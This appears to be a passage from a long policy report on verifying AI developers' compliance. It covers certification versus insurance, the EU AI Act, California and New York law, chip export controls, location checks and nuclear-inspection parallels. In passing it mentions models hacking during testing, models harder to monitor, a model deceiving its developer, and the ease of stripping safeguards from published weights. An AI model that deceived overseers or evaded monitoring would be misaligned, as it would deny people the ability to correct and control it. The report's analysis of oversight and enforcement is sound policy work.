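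### The conflict of interest and the insurance alternative

The Institute for Law & AI objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own certifiers, as websites did with TRUSTe. The institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance.

Suppose a certifier earns $5 million for approving a developer. If the developer's model later causes $1 billion of damage, the certifier may lose its reputation or licence, but it doesn't pay for the damage. An insurer that charged $5 million for a $1 billion policy would have to pay for it. If the insurer thought the yearly risk of such a loss was 2%, it would expect to pay out $20 million a year, so it would raise the price, demand better safeguards or refuse the customer.

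Supporters of IVOs have several replies. Ball's rule on revoking licences gives careful developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because a disaster caused by another client could end their own protection. But if one certifier covered most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to remove all its clients' protection at once. Ball also suggests limiting how many of a certifier's staff can come from the industry and requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies.

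Fathom reports that Anthropic has proposed paying evaluators from pooled funds. If a public body also assigned the evaluators, a developer could neither choose a lenient one nor threaten to stop paying a strict one. That would remove most of the conflict of interest without involving insurers.

Insurance has weaknesses too. An insurer's loss stops at the policy limit, so a $100 billion catastrophe would cost it no more than a $1 billion accident. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, and no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines and aircraft, among others, unable to afford or even find insurance. If insurance were compulsory, insurers' reluctance to offer it could stop a careful developer from operating.

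### What signing the EU Code changes

The EU's AI Act applies to developers whether or not they sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. DeepSeek-V3 therefore counts, although it falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. The Commission is reviewing that threshold.

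The European Commission explains how it treats developers that sign and those that don't:

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Showing compliance | Can rely on the Code | Must report its own measures and explain why they are adequate |
| Supervision | The Commission concentrates on whether it follows the Code | May get more requests for information and for access to its models |
| Signing only some chapters | Gets the benefits only for those chapters | Not applicable |
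| Changing its mind | Can withdraw at any time | Can sign at any time |

The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. But signing gives much less protection than Ball's safe harbour. It doesn't stop victims from suing, and following the Code doesn't earn a company the Act's formal presumption of compliance, which requires following official European technical standards.

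The Commission suggests that a non-signatory carry out a gap analysis, which compares its own measures with those in the Code. A company such as Meta that refuses to sign may therefore still have to justify each departure from the Code. This gives the Code influence over companies that have not signed it. It also gives a company with enough lawyers to write a good gap analysis less reason to sign.

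### The EU's powers and its first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists powers to demand documents, evaluate models and ask for corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is the same as for the marking duties: €15 million or, if worldwide turnover exceeds €500 million, 3% of that turnover. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

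The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains how the Commission chose which companies would receive formal requests. It sent safety questions to some of the most advanced developers, and copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close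 contact with them. Cooperation may therefore spare a company a formal request, but Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether non-signatories received more requests than signatories.

The best-known cases concern two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent them questions about the summer's hacking incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November, Uuk reports, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

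Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson saying it had "only sent requests for information" so far. The Commission has not publicly opened a comparable case against a non-signatory. This shows that signing doesn't prevent scrutiny, but it doesn't mean signing was a mistake, since the incidents drew attention to OpenAI and Anthropic.

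A legal dispute over the Act's research exemption could decide how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents, which happened during testing, could still count as a failure of risk assessment, though some legal experts doubt this. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. If regulators and courts instead read the exemption broadly, a developer could avoid the Act by keeping its most dangerous model for internal research.

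A general duty brings more developers under the rules, but enforcing it also takes staff, because someone still has to verify what developers say. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before its powers began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company that received a request in August. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, warns that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Martino Lena adds that developers still partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough.

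### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
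| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with yearly revenue above $500 million | Essentially the same |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model | Similar |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

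Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty, so a once-voluntary attestation becomes enforceable. This gives the company a reason to promise only what it is sure to do. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so a cautious lawyer can reduce the risk of a penalty by making the framework vague.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which registries that begin at public release would miss. But the law's definition of a serious incident is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that hacked another company without hurting anyone might not qualify.

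The penalties are small for these companies. A developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes and the EU's maximum fine in 11 days. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports on a September 2026 Senate bill that goes further, in which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner propose a permanent AI Safety Board and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a year could cost $91 million.

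The federal government may override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft legislation that would replace many of them. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026 (Mills, 2026, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*). If Congress replaced the state laws with a purely voluntary scheme, American developers that declined to join would no longer have the main duties that now apply to them.

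### Government purchasing

A government can also refuse to buy from developers that don't provide an attestation. This works without any power over the company, as long as the company wants the contract.

The US government already attaches conditions to its AI purchases. A White House memo from December 2025 requires federal agencies to obtain documents from companies that sell them language models, including an acceptable use policy and basic information about the model. But the memo is mainly about political neutrality and doesn't require a safety case. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. That rule depends on who made the model, so DeepSeek couldn't get the ban lifted by accepting better verification.

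Purchasing rules could have more influence if they rewarded verification. For example, an agency might require an outside audit and accept one done for the White House Accord, the EU Code or an IVO. A company that objects to one scheme could then choose another.

Direct sales to the government are a fairly weak incentive for the largest developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full amount, received in a single year, would be 1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion a year. A rule would be a stronger incentive if it also covered the AI that government contractors use in their work, because developers would then risk losing those customers too. A developer with no interest in government work could still ignore the rule.

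### Who stays out of reach

| Non-participant | Safe harbour | Duty for everyone | Purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company that dislikes the terms | Attractive if it fears lawsuits | Binds it anyway | Matter if it wants contracts |
| Small start-up | Rarely worth the cost | Often below the highest thresholds | Could matter a lot |
| Company that uses its model only internally | Little value, since it has no outside users | SB 53 covers it if it is large enough; the AI Act's reach is disputed | Little effect |
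| Foreign developer with local customers | Useful if victims could sue it | Risks losing the market | Matter if it wants contracts |
| Foreign developer with no local assets, staff or customers | No value | Almost impossible to enforce | No effect |
| Anonymous developer | No value | No known person to enforce it against | No effect |

Regulators can most easily enforce duties against companies at home. In 2026 China's internet regulator sanctioned apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking its labelling rules, according to Mills. A fine has little effect on a foreign company with no local assets, and excluding it from the market puts pressure on it only if it earns money there. In the safe harbour formula, *A* is zero for such a developer, so raising the damages doesn't change its decision.

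Downloadable models make this worse, because a developer can have many users in a country without having any customers there. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) reports that European companies are increasingly adopting Chinese open models, and that Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen into some of its software. The AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level. They don't need a representative in the EU, although they must still publish a summary of their training data, as the European Commission notes.

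A regulator can act against local businesses that use a model, even if the model's developer has no local offices or bank accounts. Siemens, for example, has both in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the duties of the model's provider. This protects customers of established businesses, but it doesn't affect someone who downloads the weights for private use.

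Someone who modifies an existing model will usually avoid the AI Act's duties for model providers too. The guidelines normally treat a modifier as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that. Even if a lower threshold covered the modifier, the regulator would still have to identify anyone using a pseudonym.

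A recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which the company had meant to share only with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept passing copies around on file-sharing networks. An order against the original developer would be no more effective at retrieving copies of a model that someone had deliberately released anonymously.

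Anonymity is much easier for someone modifying a model than for someone training a frontier model from scratch. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed. A developer can release the model under a false name and never deal with a customer, but it still has to obtain the chips.

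## Making chips and cloud access depend on participation

A developer has to buy or rent its chips from somebody. If the law makes suppliers refuse any customer that won't accept verification, the regulator needs power only over the suppliers and doesn't have to know who the developer is.

The American rules on AI chips, which have the widest reach, depend mainly on where a buyer has its headquarters, not on whether it accepts verification. A Chinese developer can't get the best chips by accepting safety checks, and an American developer can buy as many as it can afford even if it has refused every opt-in scheme. But a government could add a verification condition to the same rules, and their record gives some idea of how well that would work.

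### From lithography machine to data centre

Very few companies can do the early steps in making an AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* names most of those in the chain for a chip such as Nvidia's H100:

1. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. Nobody else makes them.
2. Nvidia designs the chip, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures it with ASML's machines. TSMC makes almost all the world's advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculations.
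3. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the logic chip busy.
4. TSMC joins the logic chip and the memory in one package, using a process called CoWoS that has no rival at a similar scale.
5. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the packages into servers.
6. A data centre operator installs the servers, then uses them or rents them out.

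A government could attach a condition at any of these stages.

| Stage | Companies | A possible condition |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Sell only to factories that let inspectors count their output |
| Manufacturing | TSMC, for almost all advanced chips | Work only for approved designers |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Supply only known packaging plants |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Enter every finished chip in a registry |
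| Servers | Several large makers and many resellers | Sell only to buyers that accept verification |
| Data centres | A large number of operators | Accept inspections and check who rents the chips |

Conditions are easiest to enforce at the start of the chip supply chain, where there are so few companies that one inspector could visit them all. But ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, doesn't know which developer will eventually use a chip made with one of them. Conditions on developers have to apply near the end of the chain, where there are many more sellers, so a workable system would probably register chips at the packaging plant and track them from there.

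*How to Catch a GPU* predicts that such tracking would be technically sufficient for new chips if governments also presume against transfers outside the system and stop production at any factory they can't monitor. As a last resort, they could halt all production. The study does not address whether companies and governments would accept these measures.

The United States can set conditions for factories abroad because its export rules cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can therefore need an American licence even if it never enters the United States.

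### Licences, end-use checks and approved buyers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American export controls on chips. An exporter that wants to sell a controlled chip applies for a licence and explains who will use the chip, where and for what. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or add conditions. In an end-use check, officials visit the buyer before or after delivery to see whether the chips are where they should be and whether the stated use looks genuine.

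In 2024, BIS created the data centre validated end-user programme, which operators can choose to join. An operator that applies goes through a single review of its owners, security and customers, and agrees to report to BIS and allow inspections. Suppliers can then send it certain chips without individual licences, according to JD Supra. Joining can get an operator its chips months earlier, because licensing each shipment separately is slow.

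The slower BIS is with ordinary licences, the more valuable that reward is. But BIS also needs staff to review applicants to the approved-buyer programme, and few operators would apply if it had long queues too. *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026), a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of a Bloomberg article, mentions staff shortages and licensing delays at BIS.

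In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to extend this approach to most of the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) expanded both the licence requirements and the ways for approved buyers to avoid them. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to provide large numbers of chips to companies and countries that accepted safety and security conditions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the biggest attempt to make chip access depend on such conditions was never properly tested.

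Baker and colleagues suggest that if verifiers could confirm how a buyer uses exported chips, governments could control particular uses instead of banning sales to whole countries, and chipmakers would earn more. Chinese developers would then have a reason to accept verification, which they lack today. But the technology isn't ready yet.

### The American rules in December 2026

American controls on AI chips began in October 2022, and for most of the time since then BIS has presumed that it would refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China. In January, BIS (2026) switched to case-by-case review for chips below two limits, one on memory speed and the other a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H200 and H100 both do about 1,979 trillion operations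 a second on 8-bit numbers, so their TPP is about 15,800. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, which is still over the limit.

Sales to China have been erratic since then. By July more Chinese buyers had American licences, but deliveries were negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). China also had to approve the imports, and the first H200s did not reach ByteDance and Tencent until August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products in the quarter that ended on October 25, but on November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

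BIS issued a much broader rule that took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, added licence requirements for five countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion, and put new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies.

| Who wants the chips | Position in December 2026 |
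|---|---|
| Company in China, for H200-class chips | BIS reviews each licence application |
| Company in China, for faster chips | BIS presumes that it will refuse |
| Chinese-headquartered company, for a site in another country | Needs a licence |
| Company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Needs a licence, with an exclusion for qualifying American-headquartered companies |
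| Data centre that will rent a large amount of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies | Needs a licence |
| American developer, for a site in the United States | Needs no export licence |

The requirement in the third row predates November. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), a legal commentary, reports that BIS restated it in June. The requirement also applies to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. None of the rows mentions a developer's safety practices.

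### Renting chips from a cloud provider

A developer can also train a model on chips rented from a cloud provider. Renting has a big advantage for regulators, because a provider can cut off a customer within minutes, while a government may never recover a chip that somebody has sold.

To decide whom to serve, a provider needs customer checks similar to those banks make. It would ask for a company's registration, headquarters and ultimate owner, and compare the answers with sanctions lists. It would ask for more information from customers that want thousands of connected chips for several weeks, since such a request suggests a large training run. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report some large training runs.

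The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP. It also covers data centres that change their use later, and it adds together centres that share work over a network. Operators that already provided this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule does not create a general duty to identify customers.

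Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At 40% of top speed, they could perform 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, or just under 10^25 in a year. Training a model with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 used would take them about four months. The limit is low enough to make the largest training runs impractical, but it would still allow a run of a size that was close to the frontier two years ago.

BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around restrictions on physical shipments. The rule attaches the condition to the chips because American export law was written for goods, and renting out a computer doesn't obviously export anything. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about past rentals open to dispute. Nvidia said on November 30 that it was applying the rule worldwide and that it supported efforts in Congress to give the rule a clearer legal basis.

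A cloud provider could enforce an opt-in regime in much the same way. For example, the law might require a registry number from anyone who rents more than 1,000 H100s for over a month. The provider could check the number automatically, as Chinese app stores can with filing numbers. A developer with its own data centre could avoid this check, so chip sellers would need to apply the same rule.

### Checking location by signal delay

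Licences and customer checks depend on knowing where chips are after the sale. One way to locate them relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, or about 300 km per millisecond.

A verifier's server, called a landmark, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because the signal has to travel both ways, a reply after *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most

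300 × *t* ÷ 2 = 150*t* km

away. Light in an optical fibre is about a third slower and cables rarely run straight, so the true distance is usually much less than this. The owner of a chip could delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer unless something closer to the landmark had the key.

In this example the landmark is in Singapore, which is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the closest Chinese province.

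| Reply time | Greatest possible distance | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milliseconds | 600 km | The chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland |
| 12 milliseconds | 1,800 km | The same |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | It could be in southern China, or in Singapore on a slow network |
| No reply | No limit | Nothing definite |

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers this method less precise than GPS but much harder to fool, and precise enough for export controls. It also concludes that a software-only version would be feasible soon and fairly cheap. CSET's later *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) is more cautious. In it, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen call the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and think other writers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings. They expect location checks mainly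 to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. They would have inspectors follow up suspicious results, and would make a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

As with unsigned photographs, a missing reply is a useful signal only when almost everyone else takes part. Suppose a million chips should reply, but 20,000 of them have gone to forbidden buyers, who keep them offline. If 10% of the legitimate chips are also silent because of faults, firewalls or secure networks, only 17% of the silent chips are in the wrong hands. If legitimate owners reduce that 10% to 1%, the 17% rises to 67%, and inspectors would have a list worth following up.

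A location check also can't show who is using a chip or what for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with links to China. Even a perfect map of every chip would therefore need to be combined with customer checks. The article also argues that tracking at scale isn't feasible, which is harder to accept now that Nvidia has a working system.

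Location checks were not yet a legal requirement in mid-November 2026. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to build security mechanisms into advanced chips and report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It was one of three chip-security bills senators were considering for the annual defence act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the bill would allow location checks through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet them.

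Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence system lets customers confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* counts worldwide. Nvidia plans to make the system compulsory for non-American neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips). Neoclouds that buy from Nvidia or its partners would then have to use it to get chips, without any change in the law.

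### How many chips smugglers divert

The best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they relied on public evidence, such as news reports about particular deals, and had to allow for unreported smuggling.

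The number of chips smuggled into China is probably well above 10,000, Grunewald and Fist's lowest figure, but the handful of reported deals can't settle whether it is 50,000 or 300,000. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a New York Times report of a vendor in Shenzhen arranging a shipment worth over $100 million, and a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million had reached Russia in six months, or about $37,500 a chip. At that price, 10,000 chips would be worth $375 million, less than four shipments like the one in Shenzhen. Grunewald and Fist's middle figure would be worth $5.3 billion, or more than fifty such shipments.

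CSET did not offer a better number in September 2026. Feldgoise and colleagues called the diversion of chips indisputable and its exact volume unknown.

The total may also matter less than how many smuggled chips one developer can gather. If all 140,000 were H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. If 200 buyers split them evenly, each would have 700, slightly fewer than a Chinese company can now rent abroad without the new licence. None of the public estimates covers how the chips are distributed among buyers.

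Nvidia used to say that it had found no evidence of diversion. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had not acknowledged smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). His statement is good evidence that smuggling happens, because Nvidia had strong reasons to keep denying it, but it is little help in estimating the amount.

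Nvidia chief Jensen Huang said the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and that senators accused Nvidia of putting profit before national security.

Nvidia inspected the sites of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, and stopped selling to it in June 2025. Huang testified that the inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look at some of the boxes, but that he still believed it had not diverted chips to China. Nvidia therefore cut off a large customer for seeming reluctant to be inspected, without proof of wrongdoing. A supplier can do this much faster than a court or a treaty body could, but it gives up revenue each time, so Nvidia can't be expected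 to look for reasons to lose customers.

BIS has little capacity to look harder for smuggled chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained and says this has made a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible.

### Whether controls encourage substitutes

Critics of export controls expect them to build up China's chip industry, as exclusion built up India's reactor industry. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) recalls Huang saying in April that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. The argument is that if Chinese developers keep using American chips, Washington keeps the power to withhold them. There is some support for the critics' view, since James reports that Chinese chips already dominated the local market by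 the time the first H200s arrived in August.

Tang and Tran (2026) reply in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that selling H200s does not appear to have changed China's drive to make its own chips, but does help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. China's behaviour in 2026 fits this. James says China made its companies apply for import licences and required most of their American allowance to remain outside the mainland. A government that wanted to stay dependent on Nvidia would be unlikely to do either. China had also set targets for making more of its own chips in 2015, seven years before the controls began.

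Both sides may be right about different periods. The controls probably strengthened a policy that already existed, and easing them in 2026 was too late to reverse it. This is a reason to doubt that more sales would restore American leverage, but it doesn't show that the original controls did no harm.

The stop-start sales also weaken any regime that offers chips as a reward. The US government allowed H200 sales in January, the first chips arrived in August, and Nvidia stopped shipping in November. A Chinese company that had opened its data centres to inspectors in return for a steady supply would have received about three months of deliveries. Few developers would accept intrusive checks for a reward that could disappear so quickly, but unpredictability does not weaken the threat of exclusion.

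### What supply controls can't reach

Chinese chips are the most obvious gap, since American conditions don't apply to a developer that can buy enough of them. The shortage of EUV machines still limits how many advanced chips China can make. *How to Catch a GPU* considers secret factories for frontier AI chips infeasible at present, because of their size and complexity, but this doesn't constrain China, which has no need to hide its factories from the US government because it never accepted American rules.

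A slower problem is that training will need fewer chips as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s to train today and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. After three years, 370 would be enough, less than half the number that triggers the November rule on rentals. Regulators could lower the limit, but would then have to check many more harmless customers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that improved algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. *How to Catch a GPU* gives a more optimistic view of new chips, since tracking each one from the factory works in principle even if a violation requires only a few.

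Published weights let a developer avoid training altogether. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H200s. No seller could realistically demand a safety case from every customer that buys one server. Chip controls can therefore delay the training of a new frontier model but do very little to stop someone from modifying or running one whose weights are already published.

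Conditions on new sales also don't cover the chips that people already own. A developer that bought 10,000 H100s in 2024 needs only repairs and software updates from the seller, and it can use the chips for years. Newer chips will gradually make the existing stock less important, but until then a verification regime can cover that stock only by locating it.

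## Finding development that nobody declared

Some owners will declare the chips they already have, but verifiers will have to find the rest. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. They missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, whose government had agreed to inspections. But a network of sensors has detected every nuclear test announced by North Korea, which never signed the treaty banning such tests.

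### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, but its weapons programme came to light only after the Gulf War of 1991. Until then, the agency could check that a country's declaration was correct but not that it was complete (Carnegie Endowment, 2012).

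DFAT's *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry, describes how Iraq disproved the inspection system designers' assumptions that few countries could afford a separate, secret nuclear industry and that inspectors would easily spot one. Iraq did much of its secret work far from any declared site, and some of the rest at declared sites, in buildings that inspectors had no right to enter on routine visits. Governments had insisted on that limit around 1970, partly because they feared industrial espionage, which also worries many AI developers. Iraq's uranium enrichment was discovered more by luck than by inspection, since the first evidence came from microscopic particles on the clothes of hostages Iraq had held.

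The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, existing agreements allowed inspectors to start using satellite images and testing for traces of nuclear material, but inspectors needed new legal powers to see a country's whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste. A country that adopts the protocol must also report related work that involves no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can go anywhere on a declared site with as little as two hours' notice. They can visit other places with 24 hours' notice if they have information that doesn't match the declaration.

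The protocol is voluntary, even for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 144 countries had a protocol in force at the end of June 2025, and 47 had an inspection agreement but no protocol. Some of the 47 consider ordinary inspections sufficient and the protocol a needless burden, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). Egypt refuses the protocol because Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is also why Egypt stays out of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

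The major violations between 1997 and about 2008, when the Australian paper came out, all involved countries without a protocol in force: Libya, Iran and probably Syria. This doesn't prove that the protocol deterred other countries, because a government planning a secret programme has a reason to refuse it, and that alone could explain the pattern.

The paper recommended that suppliers sell nuclear technology only to countries that adopt the protocol. A proposed US agreement with Saudi Arabia, which Congress has yet to approve, would not impose that condition. Inspectors could make short-notice visits only to declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Those terms would cover the buildings that Iraq kept closed at its declared sites, but not the work it did elsewhere.

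Even with the protocol, inspectors need a long time to rule out secret work. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 countries that had both the protocol and full inspections. For another 61, it could vouch only for declared material, because it was still assessing whether there was anything else. More access wouldn't necessarily speed this up. The Australian paper argues that inspectors mainly need information pointing to a particular place, and that stronger rights of entry are unlikely to make up for lacking it.

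The protocol also does nothing about a country that refuses all inspections. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009, and the agency now watches it mainly by satellite. That was enough for the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, to report in November 2026 that North Korea had extended an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. But Yongbyon has been known for decades, and it's much easier to notice a new building at a known site than to find an unknown site.

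### How sensors detect nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions, but it can't take effect until nine more countries ratify it, including the United States, China and North Korea. The organisation set up to verify it, the CTBTO, has built its monitoring network anyway. Floyd (2026) reports in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* that 307 of 337 planned facilities are running. They measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive material in the air.

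The CTBTO's monitoring network was only about 60% complete when North Korea held its first nuclear test in October 2006, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. Two weeks later, a station in Canada, 7,500 km away, detected a radioactive gas that confirmed the explosion was nuclear. In 2013, the network sent data to governments before North Korea had announced its third test, according to the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. More than 100 stations recorded the sixth and largest test, in September 2017.

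North Korea announced all six tests, so this record can't show whether anyone has secretly conducted a smaller one. The network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. After reports of a possible test in the hundreds of tonnes on June 22, 2020, Floyd said the network had recorded nothing resembling a nuclear test that day. That is weak evidence against a test below the network's limit. The treaty provides other tools for small explosions, including on-site inspections, but nobody can use them until it takes effect. The countries that haven't ratified it are therefore preventing inspections even in countries that have.

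Sensors can detect a nuclear test in a non-participating country because the explosion also shakes the ground in other countries. An AI training run uses electricity and produces heat, but sensors across the border can't detect either, so verifiers have to look for the building that houses the computers.

### Escape, acquisition and hidden capacity

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, wrote *How to Catch a GPU* to find out which parts of an AI agreement would be hardest to enforce. They divide enforcement into three problems:

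- Preventing escape means making sure that nobody uses supervised chips to break the agreement.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means making sure that new chips go only to supervised sites, mainly by tracking them from the factory.
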